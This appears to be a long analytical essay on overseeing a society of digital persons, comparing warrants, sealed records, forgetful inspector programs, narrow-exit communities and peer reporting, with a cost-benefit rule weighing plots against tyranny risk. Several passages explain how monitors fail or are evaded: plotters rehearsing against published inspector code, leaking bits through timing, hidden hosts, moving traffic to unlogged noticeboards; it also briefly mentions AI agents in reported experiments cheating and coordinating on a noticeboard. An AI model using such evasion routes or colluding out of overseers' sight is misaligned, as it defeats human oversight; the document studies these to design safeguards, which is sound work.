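Judges may approve almost every warrant request. The secret American court that authorises surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its chief judge said in 2013 that it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of recent applications, so the low refusal rate makes the court look more lenient than it was. A society of digital persons could check for this problem by publishing how many warrants judges refused and how many led to evidence of a crime. If judges approved nearly every request and most searches found nothing, warrants would have become a formality. The society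 could also require the overseer to tell people afterwards that it had read their messages.

Unless somebody keeps copies of the residents' messages, a warrant gives investigators access only to messages sent after a judge signs it. If the residents encrypt their messages, investigators may not be able to read even those.

### The dispute over encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys to a message, so the company that carries it can't read it. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it couldn't do this without weakening the encryption for everyone else.

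In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case brought by a Telegram user, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence. The court considered it disproportionate to weaken everyone's encryption to read a few people's messages. It also objected to a Russian law that made companies store the content of all users' messages, and to the security services' direct access to those messages. The judgment doesn't forbid reading a suspect's messages by other means. But it is a strong argument against giving an overseer of digital persons a master key, even one that may be used only with a warrant, because such a key could decrypt everyone's messages.

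The European Union has been arguing about encrypted messages since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed what critics call Chat Control, a law against child sexual abuse material. The proposal originally included scanning encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Companies already have temporary permission to scan unencrypted messages. EU governments renewed that permission in July 2026, extending it until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

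The argument over the permanent law resembles the choice between screening and warrants. National governments want companies to keep the right to scan voluntarily. By November, at least nine of them wanted that right to cover new images and adults' attempts to groom children, as well as images already on a list. The European Parliament prefers compulsory searches of particular suspects. *Chat Control is in the final stretch*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, compares these to searches under a warrant. Parliament insists that a judge approve them, according to Rudl (2026), *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

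In late November, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a document leaked on 1 December reopened the question. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a report on the German site netzpolitik.org, the German Bar Association warned that a new proposal would strip the rules on voluntary scanning of their express protection for encrypted messages. As of 2 December, the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but it was uncertain whether they would.

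The lawyers fear the change would allow client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks a message before encrypting it. More than 600 scientists have signed a letter against the idea. According to TechRadar's *Over 600 scientists urge EU lawmakers to halt private message scanning*, they compare it to putting a camera in every living room to look for domestic disputes. They also say nobody can yet detect new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove such images, disagrees. Its chief technology officer has dismissed similar criticisms as misconceptions, and its head of policy thinks searching only suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

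Even if the foundation is right about child protection, its argument applies poorly to conspiracies. Its most convincing example is software that matches images against a list of known ones, much as DNA sellers compare orders with known pathogens. There is no such list of future plots, so an overseer would need software that recognised new plans in ordinary conversation, which is closer to detecting grooming. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, a trillion harmless messages a day would produce 20 billion false alarms.

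Client-side scanning, which checks a message before the sender encrypts it, would also intrude more on a digital person than on a human. A human types her message into a phone, which is separate from her mind, but Ines, a digital person, writes hers in her head. If she drafts a furious letter to her husband and deletes it, the scanner might still read it. To avoid reading her thoughts, the overseer would have to wait until she sent the letter, and by then encryption might have hidden it. The society would therefore have to ban strong encryption between residents, accept scanners at the edge of people's minds, or admit that it couldn't read everything.

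### Sealed records and several keyholders

A society could instead encrypt and store everybody's messages, and open them only if there was a serious incident and several keyholders agreed. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a key so that any three of five people could rebuild it, while any two would learn nothing about it.

His method uses curves of the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*². Any three points on such a curve determine it, but infinitely many pass through any two. The secret key is the number *a*, and each keyholder receives one point on the curve. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two points give no information about *a*.

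The keyholders might be a court, the overseer, the server's owner, the residents' elected representative and a foreign regulator. If each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, there is about a 0.9% chance that at least three are corrupt. Requiring all five keys would reduce the chance of abuse to one in 100,000. But if each keyholder also had an independent 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency, the records would stay shut in 41% of emergencies.

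Sealed records give no warning of a first attack. Afterwards, they could help investigators find accomplices before the next one, and could clear a copy of Ines who had known nothing about the attack. They would also deter some people. They would be of little use if the messages were in code, and a society might gradually accept smaller and smaller incidents as reasons to open the records.

A public log of every opening would reveal this drift, but it wouldn't reveal three corrupt keyholders who secretly combined their shares and had their own copy of the records. A body that holds no share should therefore keep the records. Even then, the judgment in Podchasov's case suggests that European judges would be suspicious of the archive. Residents would also have to trust future keyholders for as long as any copy survived.

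### An inspector that forgets

For their version of Shulman's forgetful monitors, Bostrom and Shulman also cite Robin Hanson's book about emulated minds, *The Age of Em* (2016).

Suppose an inspector program checks the virtual town every day for plots to harm the outside world. The residents and the overseer first agree on a written rule and publish the inspector's code, so that anyone can check what it is built to do. The server starts the inspector in a sealed compartment with no outside connection, and a tamper-resistant chip confirms that the program is the published one. The inspector then reads everything the residents have written since its last visit. At a fixed time it sends out a verdict of a few bits, and the server deletes everything else the inspector has learned. The next day the inspector starts again from the same saved state.

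A single bit can reveal that a plot exists but not who is involved. Picking out one resident in a town of 50,000 takes 16 bits, because 16 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 65,536 people. An overseer who could change the rule each day might ask whether anyone in the eastern half of town was organising a strike, then keep halving the area. After 16 visits, the overseer would have a name. The residents therefore need to control changes to the rule and limit the number of answers. The verdict also has to arrive at a fixed time, because an inspector could otherwise send extra information by reporting early or late.

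A "yes" from one inspector isn't enough to punish anybody. A second inspector of a different design could check the answer and, if it agreed, tell a judge which messages to open. If Ines's lunchtime joke fooled neither inspector, no reviewer would see it.

#### How the inspector could fail

The published code would also help plotters, who could run their own copy of the inspector and rewrite their messages until it found nothing. Shulman proposes publishing the program that surrounds the monitors and protects them from tampering. This would show residents where information could go without giving plotters the monitors' minds to practise on. Residents would then need another reason to trust those minds, and Shulman suggests testing a saved mind exhaustively, including in staged situations, before copying it.

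If an inspector caught all of 300 staged plots, its makers could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of similar plots. They would still know little about how well it handled messages in an unfamiliar code. Staging plots during ordinary visits would be the best way to notice that an inspector was failing, since deleting its memory destroys the evidence of how it reached a wrong verdict.

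Two sides that distrust each other could build the inspector together, but one might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for AIs that enforce treaties, and suggest that the less sophisticated side design the AI and the more sophisticated side inspect it. This works only if the less sophisticated side can design a capable enough AI, which a human overseer might be unable to do if the residents were much cleverer than its engineers.

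The inspector may also be a digital person, in which case deleting its memories could wrong it. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survived, and slightly fewer that the person died. On views that emphasise psychological similarity, restoring last night's saved state might be no worse than forgetting a wild party. But an inspector that spent an eight-hour visit running at a thousand times human speed would lose eleven months of experience. Short visits, willing inspectors, or a program with no experiences would be much easier to defend.

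#### Structured transparency

Andrew Trask and colleagues developed a more general version of the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They want people to be able to use information for an agreed purpose without getting access to the rest of it. For example, a customer who shows a barman her driving licence to prove her age also reveals her address. A better system would confirm only that she was old enough.

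Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. Input privacy lets somebody process information without seeing it, as the sealed compartment lets the overseer do. Output privacy stops the recipient from working out the original information from the result, which is why the verdict is short. Output verification confirms that the program did the agreed calculation. Input verification confirms that the information was genuine. Flow governance settles who may change the arrangement.

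The inspector's weak point is probably input verification. The chip can prove which program ran, but it can't prove that the host showed the program every message or that the host has no second, hidden computer. Meters and surprise visits would help. Finding an undeclared machine would suggest that the inspector's earlier verdicts on that host can't be trusted.

### Is a machine still a watcher?

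People often mind less when a computer reads their messages than when a person does. An essay by the ACLU, the American civil-liberties group, calls this distinction an illusion. It argues that people fear eavesdropping for its consequences, so a stupid program that alerts an intelligence analyst can be worse than an intelligent friend who keeps a secret. It gives the example of the Czech police, who ruined a leader of the Prague Spring by broadcasting private conversations in which he had talked as people do with friends.

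This is a good objection to ordinary message screening, but it supports using an inspector that deletes what it doesn't report. According to the essay, confidences are safest with an intelligent mind that is cut off from consequences, such as a priest bound to secrecy. An inspector that reports only plots to kill people and deletes everything else comes close to that, and it couldn't broadcast Ines's quarrel with her husband.

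It could still accuse her wrongly. American courts have faced a similar problem with drug-sniffing dogs. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a dog's sniff of luggage was not a search, partly because it revealed only whether the luggage contained drugs. In a 2005 dissent, Justice David Souter objected that dogs make mistakes, citing tests in which they gave false alarms 12.5% to 60% of the time. When a dog is wrong, the police open an innocent person's bag. How much an inspector intrudes likewise depends on how often it is wrong and on what the overseer does after a "yes".

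Fear of consequences also can't be the whole objection. If a neighbour secretly watched Ines undress every night and never told anyone, most people would think he had wronged her. A digital inspector with feelings and opinions may be more like that neighbour than like a luggage scanner. People also censor themselves according to what they believe about the watcher, so an inspector that really forgot everything would do little to reassure residents who doubted the deletion. They might trust it more after several years in which nothing they had said harmed them.

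### Private communities with narrow exits

A society could leave a community's internal life entirely private but allow it only a few supervised connections to the outside. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss a related idea in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They call a market in which AI agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy", and classify such markets by whether somebody designed them and by how permeable they are, meaning how freely they exchange goods and money with the human economy. They expect a vast and highly permeable one to emerge if nobody plans otherwise. A less permeable market would make it harder for trouble among the agents to spread to humans.

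Monitoring a community as a whole, rather than each resident, lets the overseer add up everything its residents buy. If Ines and her nineteen friends live in the same community, splitting the purchase among them doesn't make it harder to detect. This works best when communities are small. If residents each spend $100 a month outside, a community of 50 spends $5,000 a month, and $200,000 of weapon parts would be conspicuous. A town of 50,000 spends $5 million a month, and the same parts could pass unnoticed.

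Plotters could respond by spreading out over several communities. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with present AI agents. An organisation can control a system in which it governs every agent, but when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation can control. Each community involved in a plot might see only an ordinary purchase, so somebody would have to compare the communities' records to detect the plot.

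Residents can also carry a plan out in memory when they move. A narrow exit can trap people with an abusive host, so such communities would need welfare inspectors and an enforceable right to leave. If the overseer found goods outside that no exit had recorded, it would know it had missed a connection. A community that nobody ever left would also warrant an inspection.

### Relying on residents to speak up

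The overseer could read only what residents chose to report. Groups working on risky projects would have to use channels that every member could read, so that anyone who disapproved would have a chance to find out. In DeepMind's experiment, more agents objected to the cheating than took part in it, but nobody was reading their complaints.

If each of twenty members has an independent 5% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. With three members, it is 14%. If the members are copies who all reason alike, the chance could stay at 5% however many join. Peer reporting is therefore weakest against small or uniform groups, which are also hard to catch by screening. It can catch internal harms such as threats and fraud if the victims or their friends dare to complain.

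Encryption needn't prevent people from reporting messages. Facebook developed a method called message franking, which lets the recipient of an encrypted message prove to the company who sent it. The company can read only the messages people report. Ines could report a threat in the same way, and a liar couldn't forge a threat in her name.

Rewards might produce more reports, as immunity did when UBS and MAN exposed their cartels, but they would also attract people who wanted to provoke a crime and then report it. A duty to report only serious dangers, with no payment for gossip, would do less damage than East Germany did by recruiting informers among friends, though residents might still grow careful around each other. After each serious incident, the overseer could detect some failures by asking who had known and why they had kept quiet. If people had reported it and nobody had answered,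 the overseer would be at fault.

### Safeguards on the overseer

All these designs would be dangerous if an overseer could quietly extend them. Forethought accepts this about its own proposal for a nightwatchman in every space colony. It thinks no current government should have such power, because technology for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It says its support for the proposal depends on its expectation that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably enforce a narrow code and nothing else.

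In 2009 a team in Australia proved mathematically that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaved as its specification required. Engineers might similarly prove that an inspector could never send out more than one bit a day, or could never connect to a network. But nobody has a mathematical definition of a conspiracy, so they couldn't prove that the inspector would recognise one and ignore a strike. The most realistic guarantee would cover what the inspector could leak and leave its judgement to testing. This guarantee would protect residents from blackmail better than from false accusations.

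A second safeguard is for towns to use different designs. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. If a hundred towns use the same one, there is a 1% chance that they all lose their protection together. If each town has its own design, the chance that at least one loses its protection rises to 63%, but it becomes almost impossible for all of them to lose it together. Forethought worries about the extra weak points because one rogue colony might be able to destroy the universe. Most crimes by digital persons, with exceptions such as causing a pandemic, would do much less damage, so towns should usually prefer variety.

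Several inspectors with different designs could also check the same town. If three inspectors were each wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Voting would help much less if the inspectors had all learned from the same examples.

Time limits force an overseer to ask again for its powers. The EU's temporary permission for scanning messages dates from 2021 and was extended in 2024. In March 2026 Parliament rejected another extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and the permission lapsed in April. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that governments had been unwilling to accept Parliament's restrictions on scanning encrypted messages, but agreed to them in July to get the permission back. The new rules expressly exclude client-side scanning, which Kosmo's *Datenschutz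 vs. Kinderschutz* points out the earlier ones did not. The deadline therefore gave Parliament bargaining power, although the temporary measure is now due to last seven years. To digital persons running a thousand times faster than humans, even a two-year permission would feel like 2,000 years, so they would want much shorter terms.

The rules will also need revision, because new weapons will appear and some old restrictions will turn out to be mistakes. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update its nightwatchmen, for example after a vote or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. It warns that making the code too hard to change could block moral progress, while making it too easy to change would let rogue actors rewrite it.

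One remedy would be to make the overseer's powers easier to reduce than to extend. A simple majority of residents might be able to end an inspection programme, while adding a new offence might need large majorities of both residents and humans outside, and a delay. But residents could then end protection that humans needed, so humans would want a veto over ending checks for the gravest dangers. In a related case, Bostrom and Shulman propose that AI security forces should exist only if several groups in society supervise them jointly. They also advise against early changes that could mistakenly remove people's will to reverse them. An overseer allowed to edit residents' minds could remove their will to revise its powers, which would make any right to do so worthless.

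| Design | What the overseer sees | Harms it can stop | How it fails | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Who writes to whom, when and how much | Purchases split between people in contact | Noticeboards, dummy messages, copies who needn't write | Plotters with no recorded contact; repeated questioning of innocent groups |
| Reading on warrant | A suspect's messages after an alarm | Plots that trip a checkpoint before they are complete | No first alarm; encryption; judges who approve everything | Few refusals and few useful searches |
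| Sealed records | Nothing until enough keyholders agree | Later attacks by the same group | Too late for the first attack; corrupt keyholders; codes | Openings for minor incidents; secret openings may never show |
| Inspector that forgets | A verdict of a few bits | Plots in readable messages, and internal harm if its rule covers it | Plotters practise on it; the host hides messages; hidden flaws | Missed staged plots; undeclared computers |
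| Private community with narrow exits | Everything that leaves, added up | External acts, including split purchases within a small community | Plots across communities; hidden connections; abuse inside | Goods no exit recorded; residents who never leave |
| Open channels with peer reporting | What residents report | Plots with a dissenting member; threats and fraud | Small or uniform groups; fear; unread complaints | Incidents that bystanders knew about; reports without answers |

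## Making the choice: a worked example and the signs of failure

A society that already has external checkpoints needs to know whether message screening would prevent more harm than it caused. One way to weigh this is to say that screening pays if

*h*(1 − *g*)*mD* > *C* + *tT*

The left side is the harm that screening prevents in an average year. *h* is the yearly chance of a catastrophic plot, *g* is the share of such plots that checkpoints stop, *m* is the share of the rest that screening would stop, and *D* is the loss if a plot succeeds. The right side is the harm that screening does. *C* is its yearly burden, including the privacy that residents lose. *t* is how much screening adds to the yearly chance that the overseer becomes a lasting tyranny, and *T* is the loss if that happens.

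### One million residents

In this example, a settlement has one million digital persons, including Ines. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Each year, there is a 1% chance that some residents try to release a pathogen that would kill a million humans. Without monitoring, such plots would kill an average of 10,000 people a year, although in most years nobody would die. If checkpoints stop 90% of the plots, they save an average of 9,000 lives a year. If screening stops half of the remaining plots, it saves another 500.

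Suppose also that a lasting tyranny over the residents would be as bad as the deaths of a million humans, and that screening has no other drawbacks. Screening is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.05 percentage points a year to the chance of tyranny. If checkpoints stop only 50% of plots, screening saves 2,500 lives a year and the limit rises to 0.25 percentage points.

A limit of 0.05% a year is less strict than it sounds, because a risk of that size adds up to about 5% over a century and 39% over a thousand years.

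The example also suggests that a society should usually improve its checkpoints before adding screening, unless the plots that worry it most never go through a checkpoint. Improving the checkpoints until they stop 90% of plots instead of 50% would save 4,000 lives a year, while adding screening to the weaker checkpoints would save 2,500. Once the checkpoints are good, far fewer plots are left for screening to stop.

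### Changing the numbers

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Screening pays only if *t* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% a year |
| Checkpoints stop 50% of plots | 0.25% |
| Checkpoints stop 99% of plots | 0.005% |
| The yearly chance of a plot is 10% | 0.5% |
| The yearly chance of a plot is 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Screening stops 90% of the remaining plots | 0.09% |
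| Screening stops 10% of the remaining plots | 0.01% |
| Tyranny is ten times as bad as the attack | 0.005% |
| Tyranny is a tenth as bad as the attack | 0.5% |
| Screening costs each resident the equivalent of three days of life a year | 0.034% |

The last row assumes that each victim of the pathogen would lose 50 years of life. Saving 500 lives then saves 25,000 years, or about nine days for each resident. If residents would give up more than nine days of life a year to keep their messages private, screening is not worth it even if it adds no risk of tyranny.

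Even a perfect classifier would only double the limit, to 0.1%, while the other assumptions can move it tenfold. But *t* is more uncertain than any of them. A critic of screening might put it at 1% a year and a defender at 0.001%, and neither would have data to prove the other wrong. Screening fails in every row of the table at 1% and passes in every row at 0.001%, so the result depends on how much screening adds to the risk of tyranny.

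This test favours designs that catch less but are harder to abuse. Suppose full screening saves 500 lives but fails the test because it adds 0.1% a year to the chance of tyranny, a harm equal to 1,000 deaths. An inspector that forgets what it reads might stop only 30% of the remaining plots, saving 300 lives, but it passes if it adds only 0.01% a year to the chance of tyranny, a harm equal to 100 deaths.

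### The price of watching everybody

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) estimates what universal surveillance might cost. Bostrom argues that if somebody discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction, and even one person in a million wanted to use it whatever the punishment, civilisation might not survive unless states could catch such people while they were still preparing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers review whatever it flags. If the price fell to about $140 per person a year, he writes, states could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He thinks this would plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

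The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and Bostrom doesn't itemise the equipment or staff. The percentage also depends on how one measures GDP. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion. That was more than 1% of world output at market exchange rates, and less than 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

At the same price per resident, the settlement would pay $140 million a year. Digital persons wouldn't need tags, since their messages are already data, but a resident who ran a thousand times faster than a human might write a thousand times as many messages. For residents who run at human speed, the running cost probably wouldn't be the deciding factor. If a year of life is worth $100,000, the nine days that screening saves per resident are worth about $2,500, and $140 is less than 6% of that. The loss of privacy could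 easily be a greater harm than the expense, and Bostrom's figure doesn't include it.

He acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance, and he offers no overall verdict. Some critics have missed this. One reader objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that opposes his argument, presented one reason for surveillance as a complete plan, and the essay's author conceded some sloppy wording.

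Bostrom also gives a reason to think *t* could be smaller than critics fear. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a new danger might come with only hours or days of warning, so he considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. He admits this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody could later switch on. But a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a harsher one begun in a crisis. He expects that the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if attackers had destroyed a few cities.

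The rule can include this risk. Suppose one successful attack in five would frighten the settlement into a lasting tyranny. If screening cut the yearly chance of a successful attack by 0.05 percentage points, it would also cut the yearly chance of tyranny by 0.01 points, and the limit on *t* would rise from 0.05% to 0.06%. Even if every successful attack led to tyranny, the limit would only double. Bostrom's point therefore strengthens the case for screening but doesn't settle it.

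### Estimates of lasting tyranny

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.005% a year, a tenth of the limit in the example. This doesn't show that screening passes, because Caplan was estimating the risk to the whole world from every cause, whereas *t* is the risk that one policy adds in one settlement.

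Two of his other estimates are closer to what the rule requires. Assuming genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the chance of lasting tyranny at 3% if parents remain free to decide how to use it, and at 10% if governments regulate it extensively. The difference is about 0.0075% a year, which is roughly what he thinks a powerful technology adds to the risk when officials control it, though his guess is about genetic screening rather than monitoring messages.

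Caplan's estimate depends most on how many independent countries exist. He puts the risk at 0.1% if their number doesn't fall and at 25% if only one is left. He argues that totalitarian states softened when their leaders died and were succeeded by people who had lost faith, largely because these successors could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. After Stalin's death, Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, and after Mao's, Deng moved China towards free markets. Under a world government, officials would have no other country to compare their own with. By the same reasoning, a settlement of a million residents among many others is much safer than one overseer for all digital persons, provided that its officials can see how the others live.

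Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make tyranny last longer. Stalin and Mao kept power for life without it, and cameras would do little to expose the secret sceptics inside a ruling party, who were the real threat to such regimes. This suggests a low value for *t*. But he also says that reading minds or extending leaders' lives could remove that threat. An overseer of digital persons might do both, since a digital ruler need not age and whoever controls the hardware could examine officials' thoughts. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that tyrants might find simulated beings easier to rule, because a tyrant who lost control could reset the simulation to an earlier point.

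These powers come from controlling the hardware, so they help a tyrant under either monitoring design. They still affect *t*, because they make any abuse that screening causes more likely to last. Suppose screening adds a 0.1% chance each year that the overseer becomes abusive. If one abusive overseer in ten keeps power permanently, *t* is 0.01%, and screening passes in the original example. If half of them do, *t* is 0.05%, which is exactly the limit.

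Caplan admits that his numbers involve guesswork. The profile by 80,000 Hours calls the risk "much lower" than 5% because most long tyrannies would not be perpetual, but Caplan's estimate only requires a tyranny to last a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' later article, *Stable totalitarianism*, uses a highly simplified calculation and estimates the risk at below 1% over roughly the next century. That is compatible with Caplan's 5%, or about 0.5% a century.

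Stricter definitions give much lower numbers. According to *David Althaus's Shortform*, the later article gives a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely. Althaus himself thinks it considerably more likely that one will control a substantial part of humanity's future, though he says he hasn't thought much about it. None of these estimates is about a million people on a server. Their main use is to show that anyone who proposes a value for *t* must say how long a tyranny has to last and whom it has to rule.

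### What the rule leaves out

Some people think a society may not trade certain rights for any benefit. If private messages had the absolute protection that human-rights law gives to thoughts, no number of lives saved would justify screening. That law protects letters less strictly, so a society could use rights to exclude some designs and the rule to choose among the others. For example, it might forbid anyone to read messages that Ines had drafted and deleted, however useful they might be.

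Adding up the gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses. In the example, screening saves humans outside the settlement, while digital persons lose their privacy and risk tyranny. If only humans voted, they might approve screening because they would lose nothing. Residents could reasonably demand a veto, or at least compensation.

The rule counts only catastrophic plots, so it leaves out internal harm. If screening also stopped threats, fraud and rewriting attacks that did as much damage each year as 200 deaths, the limit on *t* would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. But the overseer should count only harms that complaints and welfare inspections would have missed.

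Plotters will also adapt. Suppose screening stops half of the remaining plots in its first year, and plotters then learn enough to halve that share every year. By the fifth year, screening stops about 3% of them, and the limit on *t* has fallen to 0.003%. The danger of abuse has not fallen with the benefit, because the classifiers, the stored messages and the staff all remain.

Officials might adapt too. Checkpoint staff might relax because they trusted the classifiers. If the share of plots they stopped then fell from 90% to 80%, twice as many would get past them. Screening would stop half of these, leaving the settlement as exposed as before screening began.

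Finally, the rule works only if plots are rare. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or thousands. Screening has a similar limit. If ten groups got past the checkpoints with the same deadly recipe, and screening had an independent 50% chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all ten would be about one in a thousand.

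### Signs that monitoring is failing

A quiet year may mean that the overseer is doing well or that it is missing everything. The table lists signs that could help residents tell the difference.

| Sign | External-only monitoring | Message screening | Intermediate designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims find harm before the overseer does | A human is hurt by goods that a checkpoint approved | A resident produces a threat that the classifier passed | A resident exposes a plot after an inspector reported none |
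| Search powers grow | Checkpoints start to read private letters or collect contact records | The list of forbidden subjects gets longer, or messages stay in storage for longer | Judges grant warrants for minor offences, or inspectors send longer verdicts |
| Nobody examines alarms | Held orders go through when the time limit expires | Reviewers close files without reading them | Complaints and positive verdicts get no reply |
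| Traffic moves to unapproved channels | Goods appear outside that no checkpoint recorded | Colleagues stop writing to each other but go on working together | Plotters use noticeboards, or buy through communities with weaker checks |

The overseer should record who first noticed each serious harm. If victims or bystanders were first to notice 40 of the last 50, the overseer was first for only a fifth. Under external-only monitoring, this count should cover only harms that involved an external act. More harm inside the server is a reason to send more welfare inspectors, but it doesn't show that the checkpoints are letting harmful acts through.

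Growth in searches is harder to interpret, because residents can copy themselves and quickly double the population. Searches per resident are a better measure than the total. The list of offences also matters, because Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. If the overseer starts looking for acts that many residents would defend, such as organising a strike, it can no longer rely on that argument.

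Reviewers who neglect alarms may look efficient. If a proper review takes five minutes and reviewers start closing each file in ten seconds, the queue will get shorter while the monitoring gets worse. OpenAI's staff looked into the alert that led them to the agents' noticeboard in June 2026, but they let the test continue. The overseer should therefore record whether people opened each alarm and what they did about it.

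A fall in recorded messages may also have an innocent cause, such as a holiday or a quarrel. The fall is more suspicious if the people involved still finish joint projects on time. American brokers left a similar gap in their firms' records when they moved their business messages to WhatsApp. But an overseer that treated every silence as suspicious would soon be punishing people for wanting privacy, so it should first ask why so many residents are avoiding the approved channel.

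### What a periodic review should measure

A body independent of the overseer should review the monitoring at fixed intervals. Residents and humans outside should both choose its members. Its main task would be to replace the rule's invented numbers with measured ones where it can.

Checkpoints are the easiest part to test. The reviewers could place 300 staged orders for dangerous goods. If checkpoints stopped 270, the true rate for similar orders would probably lie between 86% and 93%. Even with this fairly precise result, the limit on *t* could be anywhere from about 0.035% to 0.07%.

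The reviewers should test screening on staged plots that the checkpoints have missed. If the classifiers find 100 plots and checkpoints would have stopped 90 of them anyway, screening has contributed only ten, though an overseer will want to take credit for all 100. For real plots that the classifiers caught early, the reviewers could reconstruct the orders that the plotters intended to place and, without revealing their source, ask checkpoint staff whether they would have let those orders through.

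The chance of a catastrophic plot is much harder to measure. If it were 5% a year, the settlement would still have about a one-in-five chance of going 30 years without one. Even after decades without such a plot, the reviewers could not easily tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk, so they would have to study near misses and smaller plots as well.

They would also need to find out what residents have stopped saying. Screened residents may not answer honestly if they think the overseer will read their replies. Former residents who have moved to an unscreened settlement could speak more freely, although people who left because they hated the screening would be overrepresented among them.

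The reviewers can't measure *t* directly, but they can look for conditions that would make abuse easy. They should find out how many people would have to cooperate to turn the system against residents, and whether the overseer searches its critics more often than others. If it searches 2% of residents each year but 10% of those who have publicly criticised it, it should explain the difference.

The reviewers should also test whether anyone can still switch the screening off. In a settlement of twenty towns, they could pick two at random and order the overseer to stop screening there for a month. Meters on the servers would show whether the classifiers had stopped, and the reviewers could see whether residents talked more freely. Plotters might take advantage of the month, so the checkpoints would need extra staff. If the overseer refused to stop, or secretly kept reading, the residents would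 know they no longer controlled it, and should try to end the screening permanently while they still could.
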